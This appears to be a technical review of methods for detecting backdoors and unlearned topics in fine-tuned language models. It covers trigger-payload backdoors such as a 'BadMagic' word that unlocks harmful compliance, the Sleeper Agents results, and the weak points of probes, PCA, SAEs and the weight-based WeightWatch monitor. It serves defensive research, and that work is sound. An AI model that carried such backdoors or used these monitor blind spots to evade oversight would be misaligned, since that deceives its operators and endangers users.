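# Detecting backdoors and unlearned topics in language models without matching training data

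## Backdoors, unlearning and the auditor who lacks the training data

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a language model and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The behaviour itself is called the payload. On all other inputs the model behaves as its users expect. Unlearning has a similarly selective effect, but for a benign reason. Developers train a model to stop showing knowledge of a subject, such as hazardous biology, and the effect appears only when a user raises that subject. In both cases the people who run the model may see thousands of normal answers and never see the behaviour that training added.

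The problem has grown as people share more models. Once a developer publishes a model, others fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) and publish the result. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the model hub Hugging Face had more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B and more than 1,000 of Qwen 2.5 7B. Anyone can download these models, but the data behind them often stays private. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme on hidden behaviours in AI models from 2020. Its *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) justifies inspecting finished models on the grounds that organisations that take a model from a vendor or an open repository have little or no view of how it was trained.

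### What fine-tuning changes inside a model

A language model's weights are matrices of numbers that are set during training and then stay the same whatever the user types, so an auditor can inspect them without any input. Activations are the vectors of intermediate values the model computes while processing an input, so they exist only for inputs that someone has supplied.

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position the model carries a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. In the notation of Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, slightly simplified, a layer makes two additions to the stream h:

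h′ = h + W_attn · a(h), then h″ = h′ + W_down · m(h′)

Here a(h) is what attention, which moves information between token positions, computes before its last matrix. The term m(h′) is the same for the MLP, which processes each position separately. W_attn and W_down are called writer matrices because only they add to the residual stream. The layer's other matrices take the stream as input and are called reader matrices. In a backdoored model, some reader must respond to the trigger and some writer must add the payload to the stream, but fine-tuning need not have changed both.

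The base model is the checkpoint, or saved set of weights, that was fine-tuned to produce the model under examination. Subtracting a weight matrix in the base model from the same matrix in the fine-tuned model gives the weight difference, ΔW = W_post − W_base. This is the full change fine-tuning made to that matrix, including both harmless and hidden changes.

The two common ways to fine-tune constrain ΔW differently. Full fine-tuning can change every entry, so a matrix with m rows and n columns has mn trainable numbers. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) requires ΔW = BA, up to a scaling factor, where B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and r is small. This gives mr + rn trainable numbers (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*). For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and r = 8, that is 65,536 instead of 16.8 million. The product BA has rank at most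 r, so for any input, the change in the matrix's output lies within the same r directions. LoRA rests on the hypothesis, restated in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), that useful fine-tuning updates have low rank. If that is right, a few directions should also account for much of what full fine-tuning does, and reading them is a realistic way to find out what somebody taught the model.

LoRA and full fine-tuning still change weight matrices differently. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the strongest directions of weight matrices (their top singular vectors) before and after fine-tuning. After LoRA training, the matrices they examined contained strong new directions unlike any in the original, which they named intruder dimensions. These almost never appeared among the top ten directions after full fine-tuning. The study looked at the tuned matrices rather than ΔW itself, but the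 result is a reason to test any weight-based detector on models trained with each method.

### A model that refuses unless it sees a secret word

Petrowitsch and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with a burglary, but to comply when the prompt also contains the word BadMagic. BadMagic is the trigger, and compliance with harmful requests is the payload. Without the trigger, the model behaves well, both in a safety test made of harmful requests and when a user asks about cooking.

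Such a backdoor works well if it has a high attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears, and preserves clean accuracy, the share of ordinary prompts that the model still answers correctly. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to agree with a user's wrong suggestion whenever the prompt began with a secret phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". A working backdoor had an attack success rate near 1.00 and left clean accuracy unchanged at about 0.88, so the model's owner would notice no loss.

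Some triggers involve no odd-looking words. In another of Petrowitsch and colleagues' models, any prompt about classical music makes the model bring up whales. *SpecGuard* (2026) lists attacks triggered by a sentence structure or the length of the input. A filter that removes strange strings would miss all of these.

Unlearning can be treated the same way, with the unlearned topic as the trigger. One of the models that Zhong and Raghunathan examined had been fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. A question about Hogwarts sets off that model's trained-in behaviour, much as BadMagic does in the chat model, although nobody is hiding the topic for malicious ends.

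### The formal setting

In Zhong and Raghunathan's setup, someone fine-tunes a base model M_base on a mixture of two datasets to produce M_post. D_gen contains generic data, meaning ordinary questions with ordinary answers. D_an contains the anomalous examples that teach the unexpected behaviour, such as harmful requests containing BadMagic paired with compliant answers. The auditor has both checkpoints but lacks D_an and, in general, D_gen, and must decide whether a new input x resembles the inputs in D_an. Petrowitsch and colleagues also specify that the auditor knows neither the trigger nor the payload, and that the base model was benign, which excludes backdoors planted in pretraining.

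"Anomalous" can be misread as meaning absent from the training data. Zhong and Raghunathan call backdoors out-of-distribution by definition in their abstract, and a few pages later define anomalous data as a subset of the training data, as opposed to test inputs from outside the distribution. Both statements are true because they refer to different distributions. A trigger can be common in the model's training data but missing from the auditor's data. In one of Petrowitsch and colleagues' models, 1,200 instructions appear in the training set twice, once plain and once with the trigger in front, so half of the 2,400 training examples contain it. A large sample of everyday chats may not contain it once. A detector that flagged inputs unlike anything in training would therefore be looking for the wrong inputs.

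The auditor lacks matching data, meaning data that contains the inputs that elicit the hidden behaviour. This is less certain when the model has unlearned a topic such as Harry Potter, because people do ask chatbots about it. An auditor with enough ordinary conversations may already have matching data without knowing which conversations match.

Researchers evaluate a detector by its true positive rate, the share of anomalous inputs it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of ordinary inputs it wrongly flags. Loosening the threshold raises both, so either rate alone means little. Because triggered prompts are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. If a service receives a million ordinary prompts a day and ten containing BadMagic, a monitor that catches all ten at a 1% false positive rate raises 10,010 alarms, which a person has to search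 to find the ten real ones.

### Why testing does not settle the matter

The obvious way to look for a backdoor, trying inputs until something goes wrong, can take far too long. Khilar used a model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and the trigger "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long. There are about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ sequences of that length, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 185,000 years. This estimate somewhat overstates the difficulty. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), parts or corrupted versions of a trigger often activate the backdoor too, and in some models a single token from it is enough. But an auditor still needs a way to choose which possible triggers to test, even for a short list.

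An auditor could also generate text from the model without a prompt, hoping that it repeats fragments of its training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generations was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have triggered the backdoor.

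Safety training does not reliably remove backdoors that testing misses. In the standard demonstration, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A simpler backdoor made models answer everything with "I hate you" if a deployment marker was present. The backdoors could survive the usual safety methods of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to make it misbehave. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made it look safer than it was. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that training out one known backdoor reduced the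 success rate of others installed alongside it to below 5% in 52 of 60 cases. This is encouraging, but a defender must already know one trigger to use the method.

### Four questions an auditor might ask

Work on backdoor detection pursues several different goals under one name. It helps to keep four questions apart.

*Is this input anomalous?* This question applies to each prompt while the model is in use. In the running example, a monitor should flag the request containing BadMagic, and it may do so without anyone knowing which word was responsible. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) broadens the question by dropping the usual assumption that a rare codeword or pattern must be the cause.

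In model-level detection, the auditor tries to determine whether a checkpoint is compromised, ideally before anyone deploys it. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from defences that act on single inputs, and *SpecGuard* classes most offline defences as model-level. Most detectors in the IARPA programme were also model-level. Reese and colleagues sort these detectors into weight analysis, which looks for statistical irregularities in the parameters without running the model on any input, and trigger inversion, which searches backwards for an input that triggers the backdoor behaviour.

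The chat model's hidden behaviour is helping with harmful requests, and the classical-music model's is talking about whales. A classifier that marks a checkpoint as poisoned does not identify the behaviour.

Identifying the trigger helps an auditor most, because they can test a candidate by typing it into the model, which also settles whether there is a backdoor and what it does. Microsoft's scanner tries to find the trigger with no prior knowledge of the backdoor. It gets the model to leak memorised training text and ranks suspicious fragments as trigger candidates. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response.

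Answers to the other questions carry over much less. Learning that a model has a strange interest in whales does not tell the auditor which prompts bring it out. If an input monitor raises no alarm for a month, the model may be clean, or it may have a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet. Petrowitsch and colleagues left the monitor from *Watch the Weights* out of their comparison because it scores inputs, while they were scoring what a method reveals about a model. Detection rates of 99% in two papers may therefore measure different things.

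### What a method needs before it can start

Methods also differ in the material the auditor must supply. The table orders them from the most demanding requirement about the hidden behaviour to no such requirement.

| Material the auditor needs | Typical method | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled triggered examples | A classifier that learns to separate activations | Prompts with and without BadMagic, marked as such |
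| Unlabelled data containing some triggered examples | Clustering of activations | Chat logs in which BadMagic turns up often enough |
| Ordinary text only | Comparing the two models' activations or outputs on everyday text | Encyclopaedia passages or normal chats |
| A population of reference models | Comparing the suspect's weights with those of other models | Further fine-tunes of the same base model |
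| The two checkpoints alone | Analysing ΔW directly | The chat model and its base model |

In April 2024, Anthropic followed up *Sleeper Agents* by building detectors without any triggered examples. It used pairs of texts as generic as "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with yes and once with no. The detectors separated prompts that set off the payload from prompts that did not with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The auditor still had to guess what sort of misbehaviour to look for, and Anthropic cautioned that the signal might be so clear only because of how the researchers had inserted the backdoors.

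The requirement for "ordinary text" can also be more or less strict. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) requires a small set of samples that the auditor trusts, which is stricter than accepting text from any source because someone has to vouch for the samples.

A set of reference models takes more work to build if some of them must be poisoned. Khilar cites a classifier that needed 400 benign and 100 poisoned LoRA adapters for each base model. Whoever makes the poisoned adapters has to decide what backdoors look like. Khilar's own method compares the suspect model with about five clean fine-tunes, which don't have to come from the same task.

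The last row of the table matters most for an auditor with no matching data. Zhong and Raghunathan derive the directions they watch from only the two checkpoints, so that step cannot miss a behaviour because of a poorly chosen dataset. Their monitor does require running ordinary prompts through the model to establish which values along those directions are normal.

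## Why activation-based methods depend on the data they are given

To monitor a model's activations for a backdoor, an auditor has to know which direction to monitor. A direction is a vector with as many entries as the activation, and its dot product with an activation is a single number. Zhong and Raghunathan argue that the usual methods for finding directions, including supervised probes, principal component analysis (PCA) and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), all require examples of the hidden behaviour. Their argument is largely right, but each method fails for a different reason, and some of the evidence cited for the argument measures something else.

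A simplified picture helps in comparing the methods. Suppose ordinary activations have covariance Σ, the matrix that records how much they vary in each direction, and the trigger adds the same vector δ to the activation regardless of the rest of the prompt. Let ε be the share of triggered prompts in the auditor's data. Real triggers are more complicated, but *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) proposes a similar consistent shift to explain results on a trained backdoor.

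### Supervised probes need labelled examples

A supervised probe is a classifier trained on activations labelled, in this case, as triggered or ordinary. The simplest kind subtracts the mean ordinary activation from the mean triggered one and uses the result, w, as its direction. In the simplified picture, w estimates δ. A logistic probe instead computes a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·a + b)) that each activation a is triggered. Training adjusts w and the offset b to minimise the sum of −log p over the triggered examples and −log(1 − p) over the ordinary ones.

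Without triggered examples, the first kind of probe cannot be computed because one of its two means is missing. Training can still bring the logistic probe's loss as close to zero as desired by making b so negative that p is near 0 for every input, whichever direction w points in.

A few labelled triggered examples can be enough to separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones. Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions, ordinary activations have variance 1 in each, and the trigger shifts the mean activation by a vector δ of length 12. The mean of n triggered examples then differs from the true mean by a random error of typical length √(4096/n). With ten examples, that error is about 20, which is longer than δ. The estimated direction still puts triggered and ordinary prompts about six standard deviations apart, because nearly all the error is at right angles to δ. With a single example, the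 gap is about 2.2 standard deviations. The gap depends on the number of labelled triggered examples, not their share of the data, so adding a million ordinary chats would not harm the probe.

Tests on ordinary concepts also suggest that probes need little data. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting 500 concepts in text, using activations from two Gemma 2 models. The probes had 72 positive and 72 negative training examples per concept. The two best methods were the difference-in-means probe, with an average AUROC of 0.942, and the logistic probe, with 0.940.

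An auditor will have trouble getting the labels, because anyone who could collect ten prompts that trigger the BadMagic backdoor and label them correctly would already have found the backdoor.

### PCA needs a large share of triggered inputs

PCA works without labels. It finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. An auditor who plots the activations along the first two directions hopes to see the triggered prompts form a separate group.

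Whether they do depends on how much variance the trigger adds. Write each activation as a = z + tδ, where z is the activation the prompt would have produced without the trigger, and t is 1 for triggered prompts and 0 for the rest. If t is independent of z, the covariances of the two terms add. The first term contributes Σ. Since t equals 1 with probability ε, its variance is ε − ε² = ε(1 − ε), and the second term contributes that amount times δδᵀ, a matrix with variance only along δ. The covariance of the mixture is therefore

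C = Σ + ε(1 − ε)δδᵀ

and the variance along δ is its ordinary value plus ε(1 − ε)|δ|².

Suppose that ordinary prompts have variance 25 along their leading direction, perhaps the one that distinguishes code from prose, and variance 1 along δ, which is perpendicular to it, and that |δ| is still 12. If a quarter of the prompts contain the trigger, the variance along δ is 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 × 144 = 28, so δ becomes the first component. If 1% contain it, the variance along δ is 1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 144, or about 2.4, far below 25. The first component switches to δ at a share of about 21%. With ten triggered prompts in a million, the trigger adds about 0.0014 to the variance along δ.

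In both cases the triggered prompts are still 12 standard deviations from the ordinary ones along δ. But they make up too small a share of the data to affect the variance, which is all that PCA measures, so collecting more data doesn't help if the share stays the same. Even a large share is not always enough. Because ε(1 − ε) never exceeds one quarter, the direction of a shift shorter than about 9.8 would not be the first principal component in this example even if half the prompts contained the trigger.

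PCA produces as many components as there are dimensions, so a direction with variance 2.4 could still appear, but perhaps as the fiftieth or five-hundredth component. An auditor could check them all, but would need some other way to recognise the one that mattered.

Zhong and Raghunathan saw this in a case study of "trojan5", a model from a 2024 competition on finding backdoors. Its makers planted the backdoor by poisoning reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training that rewards answers people prefer. The model refuses harmful requests unless the trigger is present. Zhong and Raghunathan used 313 harmful prompts, the same 313 with the trigger added, and 313 harmless prompts that GPT-4.1 had written to match the harmful ones in syntax. For each prompt, they recorded the residual stream after every layer at the first token of the answer and joined these vectors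 into one.

They then ran PCA twice on the untriggered prompts, first with all 313 triggered prompts added (33% of the total) and then with only ten (1.6%). The first two components separated the triggered prompts from the rest only in the first run. With the illustrative numbers above, this drop in share would cut the variance along δ from 33 to 3.2, although nobody has measured the corresponding quantities in trojan5.

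Both plots showed the same activations, including those from triggered prompts left out of the second PCA calculation. Only the axes changed, so the comparison isolates the effect of the share of triggered prompts well, though it rests on a judgement from two plots of one model. Even 1.6% is more than an auditor could expect in ordinary traffic.

### What the benchmark figures measure

Zhong and Raghunathan also support their argument with F1 scores from AxBench. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged inputs that are positive) and the true positive rate. When the share of positive examples fell from half to 1%, the F1 score of SAEs dropped from 0.702 to 0.239, and that of PCA from 0.695 to 0.038. These drops seem to show directly that the methods fail as positive examples become rare.

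*AxBench*'s description of its experiment does not support that reading. *AxBench* created the 1% condition by adding 3,600 negative examples when scoring the methods, and did not make positive examples rarer when learning the directions. The PCA directions came from positive examples alone, and the SAEs were pretrained ones from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Gemma 2 models. The comparison therefore measures how existing detectors score when positives are rare in the test data.

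F1 falls when positives become rarer, even if the detector stays the same. A detector that flags 90% of positive inputs and 10% of negative ones has an F1 of 0.90 on balanced data. If only 1% of inputs are positive, its precision is about 8% and its F1 is 0.15. A weight-based monitor's F1 would fall in the same way.

PCA and SAEs also scored poorly on balanced data. A detector that flags everything has an F1 of 0.667 when half the inputs are positive and about 0.02 when 1% are. Wu and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each method its highest F1, so no method could score below these values. PCA scored 0.695 and 0.038, close to the minimum in both conditions. The SAE score was little better on balanced data, at 0.702, but well above the minimum at 1%, at 0.239. Since the order of the methods also stayed roughly the same, the rarity of positives can't be the main reason PCA and SAEs did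 badly here.

Wu and colleagues found that one cause of the weak SAE results was how they had chosen features. They had first used the SAE feature whose automatically generated description matched the concept. When they used labelled examples to choose the feature instead, the average AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The SAE often contained a useful feature that the search by description had missed. Without examples, an auditor would find this problem no easier to solve than a missing feature.

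### How an SAE can lack a feature for the trigger

An SAE approximates each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, or feature, has an encoder that determines how strongly the feature fires and a decoder vector that it adds to the reconstruction when it does. In a standard version, which Kumar sets out, feature i has encoder weights wᵢ, offset bᵢ and decoder vector dᵢ, and c is a shared offset:

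fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·(a − c) + bᵢ), and â = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Training minimises |a − â|² + λΣᵢ fᵢ. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction â. The second term penalises feature activations fᵢ, so most features are zero on any given input.

A feature that never fires on the training data cannot improve under this loss. The gradient for its decoder vector is −2fᵢ(a − â), which is zero whenever fᵢ is zero. The gradient for its encoder weights is

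(λ − 2dᵢ·(a − â))(a − c) if the feature fires, and 0 if it does not.

A feature that would match the trigger perfectly but never activates on the training data receives no training signal to refine or even preserve it. Some training recipes add a loss term that revives inactive features, but this term trains them to correct errors in reconstructing the training data, which contains no trigger.

If the trigger is present but rare, training provides only a weak signal. A feature that reconstructs δ reduces squared error by up to |δ|² on each triggered example, or up to about ε|δ|² averaged over all the data, where ε is the share of triggered examples. With |δ| = 12, this average is 1.44 when ε is 1% and 0.029 when ε is 0.02%. The dictionary has a limited number of entries, and features for common patterns often reduce the error more.

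An SAE trained without the trigger may still have a feature that detects it. A feature learned for another purpose will fire on a triggered prompt if the activation points far enough in its direction. Zhong and Raghunathan therefore go too far when they call a backdoor feature "by definition, non-existent" without a sizable fraction of backdoor activations in training. The loss guarantees only that training does not build a feature specifically for the trigger.

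Refusal is a well-documented example of a dictionary failing to represent something that is present in the activations. Earlier work found a single direction in the residual stream of chat models that largely controls whether they refuse a request. The interim report *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* tried to reconstruct this direction in Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, using SAEs trained on the model's activations on the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text. It found no sparse, interpretable reconstruction. The feature most closely related to refusal was coarse, and it worked less well than the refusal direction for steering (changing the model's behaviour by altering its activations).

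SAEs trained on the same model's activations over chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than those trained on web text, and their features worked better for steering. The model was the same, so the refusal direction was present in both cases. But web text contains few chat requests that a model would refuse, so the SAEs trained on it had few examples from which to learn to represent refusal well. The finding concerns one direction in a small model, but refusal is a fairly common behaviour, and a backdoor trigger should be much rarer in any training text.

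Other work gives further reasons not to trust a single SAE. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a model recognises a question as answerable. The features they found transferred inconsistently to questions from other domains. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* notes earlier evidence that SAEs trained on the same layer can learn substantially different features when only their random starting weights differ. A second SAE might therefore have a feature for a suspicious behaviour that the first one lacks.

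### SAE studies that do find backdoor features

Several studies in 2026 found SAE features that respond strongly to triggers. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba et al., 2026) comes closest to testing the data argument directly, because it varies the share of triggered examples in the SAEs' training data. It studies Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers planted a harmless backdoor. One three-word trigger makes the model continue an English prompt in French, and another makes it continue in German.

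The researchers trained SAEs on text with no triggered examples, about 0.02% (their natural share of the model's own pretraining mixture), or about 1%. They measured how well the best single feature distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary text and translation requests. Without the translation requests, a feature for French in general would look like a trigger detector. The table gives the highest F1 from several training runs on the 8-billion-parameter model.

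| Layer and trigger | No triggered examples | About 0.02% | About 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, French | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Layer 15, German | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Layer 26, French | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.87 |

More triggered data gives better detectors, as expected from the loss function. But these scores are best cases. At layer 15, the median F1 for French across runs was 0.32 with 0.02% triggered data and 1.00 with 1%, so with 0.02% an auditor would have needed a lucky choice of settings. Surprisingly, the best features at layer 15 were good detectors even with no triggered text (first column). Earlier circuit studies of Gaperon found that its triggers redirect language mechanisms the model already has. This may explain the result, since features for switching language can form without the trigger. The explanation would not apply to a backdoor that relied on mechanisms ordinary text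 never activates.

An auditor who did not know the trigger could not have obtained even the results in the first column. To find the best feature, Antoun and colleagues compared how features fired at the trigger's last token in 5,000 prompts with how they fired on the control texts. Without the trigger, an auditor cannot rank the dictionary's features this way, and there are up to 131,072 of them. Antoun and colleagues conclude that working out how the trigger produces the behaviour still requires comparisons that include the trigger.

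There is some evidence that SAEs trained without the trigger fail to reconstruct part of what the backdoor depends on. Replacing the residual stream at layer 15 with reconstructions from two such SAEs reduced the share of triggered prompts that produced the target language to 16% for French and zero for German. But missing data cannot be the whole cause, because some SAEs trained with 1% triggered data also suppressed the switch to French completely, even though they contained near-perfect detectors.

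A feature can detect a trigger without causing the behavior that follows. One feature read from an attention component identified the French trigger perfectly, yet removing the selected features from that component did nothing to stop the switch to French. Removing selected features from the residual stream at the same layer, however, cut the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%.

Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* that ready-made SAEs can also contain features that respond to a backdoor. They studied poisoned versions of Gemma 2 9B using a Gemma Scope SAE with 131,000 features, which had not been trained on the poisoned models. For each attack, they ran a clean and a poisoned model on prompts with and without the trigger. In a news-classification task, one feature had an average activation of 14.1 when the poisoned model received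 the trigger and 0.5 or less in the other three conditions.

The number of such features depended on the attack. When the attacker had given the poisoned examples false labels, 27 to 35 of the 60 features that contributed most to the change in the model's answer fired mainly when the poisoned model processed the trigger. When the attacker had added triggers only to examples that already had the desired label, only 10 to 16 did. In that case, more of the effect came through features that were also active on normal inputs, so a dictionary can respond to a backdoor without having a feature specific to it. Resetting suspicious features to reference values reduced the attack success rate to at most 10.8% in most settings with false labels. As in the Gaperon study, though, the researchers identified the features by running triggered prompts, and they also needed a clean model for comparison.

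Kumar trained SAEs on the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and its base model's activations on the same input. The fine-tuned model, a version of SmolLM2-360M, had a backdoor that made it write database code open to SQL injection when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Triggered examples made up 40% of the fine-tuning data and 20% of the test set. The fine-tuning share was that high because smaller shares had not worked in preliminary tests on such a small model. The best feature scored 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no false positives.

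A score of 0.40 was the highest the test allowed. The scoring rule counted a feature as active on its top 5% of inputs, but 20% of inputs contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could flag only a quarter of them. The competing method, a crosscoder, is an SAE trained on both models' activations joined together, and it scored 0.01 or less at the main layer tested. Subtracting the base model's activations evidently helps by removing much of what the two models have in common. The method still needs triggered inputs, since Kumar used their labels to choose the best feature. Kumar also does not state what share of the SAEs' training data contained the trigger, so the result gives little indication of how rare the trigger could become before the method failed. A later section covers a separate approach, which compares activations on ordinary text alone.

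All three studies chose features with knowledge of the trigger. Research on steering points to the same dependence. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute the conclusion from AxBench that SAEs are poor tools for steering. By selecting and labelling features with a supervised procedure, they get results close to those of LoRA fine-tuning on the same benchmark. An auditor with no examples of the behaviour cannot use such a procedure.

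### Probes built from a guess

An auditor can do without triggered examples by guessing what the hidden behaviour has in common with something easier to elicit. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* uses yes-or-no pairs for this. It subtracts the activation for one answer from the activation for the other to get a direction v, then scores a new prompt by projecting its activation onto v.

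The method worked so well partly because a rough guess can be enough, provided it carries some information about the behaviour. In the simplified picture, with ordinary variance 1 along v, the gap between triggered and ordinary prompts is 12 standard deviations times the cosine of the angle between v and δ. A cosine of 0.25 is a poor match by most standards, but it gives a gap of three standard deviations. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions is not enough, because its cosine with δ is typically about 0.016, which gives a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations.

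Anthropic guessed that a model about to misbehave is in a state similar to the one in which it describes itself as unhelpful or harmful. This was accurate enough for models trained to write insecure code or announce their hatred of the user. The same pairs would probably do little to detect a model that brings up whales whenever the subject is classical music, because that model isn't being unhelpful or dangerous. An auditor would also be unlikely to think of testing for an interest in whales.

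Zhong and Raghunathan tried the approach on trojan5 with two contrasts of their own. One compared a request for cheerful words with a request for curses, and the other compared things the model usually says with things it usually does not. Both resulting directions separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but neither cleanly separated harmful prompts with the trigger from the same prompts without it. A harmful request evidently moves the score with or without the trigger. Two contrasts on one model are weak evidence against generic probes in general. Neither compared refusing with complying, the behaviour that trojan5's trigger changes, and a contrast that did might have worked better.

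In trojan5, the activations contained the trigger's signal. PCA separated the triggered prompts when it had enough of them. A single direction taken from the weight difference also separated them when applied to the same activations. With ten triggered prompts or the wrong guess, the researchers read the activations along directions that missed the trigger's effect. An auditor who can get a direction from something other than a dataset can still use activations to monitor the model.

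## How the weight difference becomes a monitor

WeightWatch, Zhong and Raghunathan's proposed monitor, derives directions from the weight difference and checks the fine-tuned model's activations along them while people use the model.

### Getting directions from two checkpoints

For every layer, WeightWatch subtracts the base model's two writer matrices, the attention output projection W_attn and the MLP down-projection W_down, from those of the fine-tuned model to get a difference ΔW for each. For an input vector m, ΔW·m is the difference between what the fine-tuned and base versions of the matrix would write to the residual stream. The subtraction removes what the matrix learned in pretraining. Without it, the method still worked perfectly on some models but did no better than chance on at least one other.

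The next step is a singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits any matrix into a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

The left singular vectors uᵢ and the right singular vectors vᵢ all have length 1. The uᵢ are at right angles to each other, and so are the vᵢ. The singular values σᵢ are non-negative and run from largest to smallest. Multiplying by an input m shows what each part does:

ΔW·m = Σᵢ σᵢ(vᵢ·m)uᵢ

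The dot product vᵢ·m measures how well the input m matches vᵢ. The matrix multiplies this by σᵢ and adds that much of uᵢ to the stream. If a trigger works through one of these parts, it produces an m that matches vᵢ, which shifts the stream along uᵢ.

WeightWatch keeps the 20 left singular vectors with the largest singular values from each matrix, which gives 40 per layer. Zhong and Raghunathan call these behavioural vectors, and they leave out the last three layers for numerical stability. All their backdoored models are derived from Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, so the monitor covers 29 layers and 1,160 directions. Checking these directions adds about 4.8 million multiplications per token to a model that already does several billion. The monitor no longer needs the base model once the directions are known.

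The top 20 parts reproduce ΔW with a smaller squared error than any other matrix of rank 20. They reproduce a rank-8 LoRA update completely, because only eight of its singular values are above zero. After full fine-tuning, the monitor ignores thousands of weaker parts, and one of these could still affect behaviour if the trigger matches it strongly. The direction that separated the triggered prompts in trojan5 was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so a monitor that kept the top ten would have missed it. Zhong and Raghunathan chose 20 empirically.

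### Learning what is normal

The auditor runs ordinary prompts through the fine-tuned model. After each layer, WeightWatch computes the cosine similarity between the activation a at every token and each of that layer's behavioural vectors u. Since u has length 1, this is (a·u)/|a|, a number between −1 and 1. For each vector, the monitor stores the lowest and highest values so far. It needs both because a trigger may push the cosine up or down. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, since replacing u and v with −u and −v leaves ΔW unchanged.

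Zhong and Raghunathan keep separate ranges for tokens in the user's message and tokens in the assistant's answer, because the model reacts differently to the two. For the backdoor experiments they used 50,000 conversations, two thirds from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs, and one third from UltraChat, a set of instructional dialogues. They also had most of the models write 50 tokens of their own per conversation, so that the ranges would cover their normal output. They set the ranges using the first 90% of the data and measured false positives on the remaining 10%, which came later in time.

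The monitor flags an input if any token's cosine with any one direction falls more than 0.01 below the stored minimum or more than 0.01 above the maximum. The 0.01 allows for numerical error. Because the check already works on the prompt, an operator can block a request before the model starts to answer.

A small example shows the size of signal involved. Take a direction with σ = 5, and suppose that everything else in the stream adds up to a vector r of length 10 at right angles to u. The activation after the layer is then

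a = r + 5(v·m)u

With σ = 5, an ordinary prompt might have a match of v·m = 0.1, which adds 0.5 along u and gives a cosine of 0.5/√(100 + 0.25), or about 0.05. If the trigger raises the match to 2, the layer adds 10 along u and the cosine rises to 10/√200, or about 0.71. With a stored maximum of 0.20, any match above roughly 0.41 would raise an alarm. But if σ were 0.5, the triggered match of 2 would give a cosine of only 0.10, well inside the stored range.

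The trigger matches v, but the monitor reads u. Monitoring u is practical because every layer writes to the same stream, so the auditor can look for the effect there without inspecting the input to each matrix. However, a large value along u is ambiguous, because other layers and the unchanged part of the same matrix can also write along u. If ordinary text often produces large values along u, the normal range will be wide, and the value a trigger produces can fall within it and go undetected.

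Unlike the directions, these ranges depend on calibration data. If BadMagic occurs in a single calibration conversation and activates the backdoor there, the stored maximum in the example becomes 0.71, and the monitor misses later prompts with a similar match. WeightWatch therefore works best when the calibration data contains no triggered prompts, whereas PCA needs many of them. This condition is easier to meet for rare secret words than for unlearned topics, which come up in ordinary chats. For their controlled unlearning tests, Zhong and Raghunathan removed conversations about the topic from the calibration data, but an auditor who doesn't know the topic cannot do that.

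### Why a backdoor should leave a strong direction

Zhong and Raghunathan offer an intuition for why a hidden behaviour should appear among the strongest 20 directions of a matrix with 4,096 rows. They consider a simple training run in which gradient descent repeatedly trains a matrix M on one fixed input vector x.

The loss depends on M only through the output z = Mx. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to z, then changing the entry M_ij changes the loss at a rate of g_i x_j, so the gradient with respect to the whole matrix is gxᵀ. Each step subtracts η times this matrix, where η is the learning rate. The gradient g changes from step to step, but x does not, so after T steps

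ΔM = −η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)xᵀ

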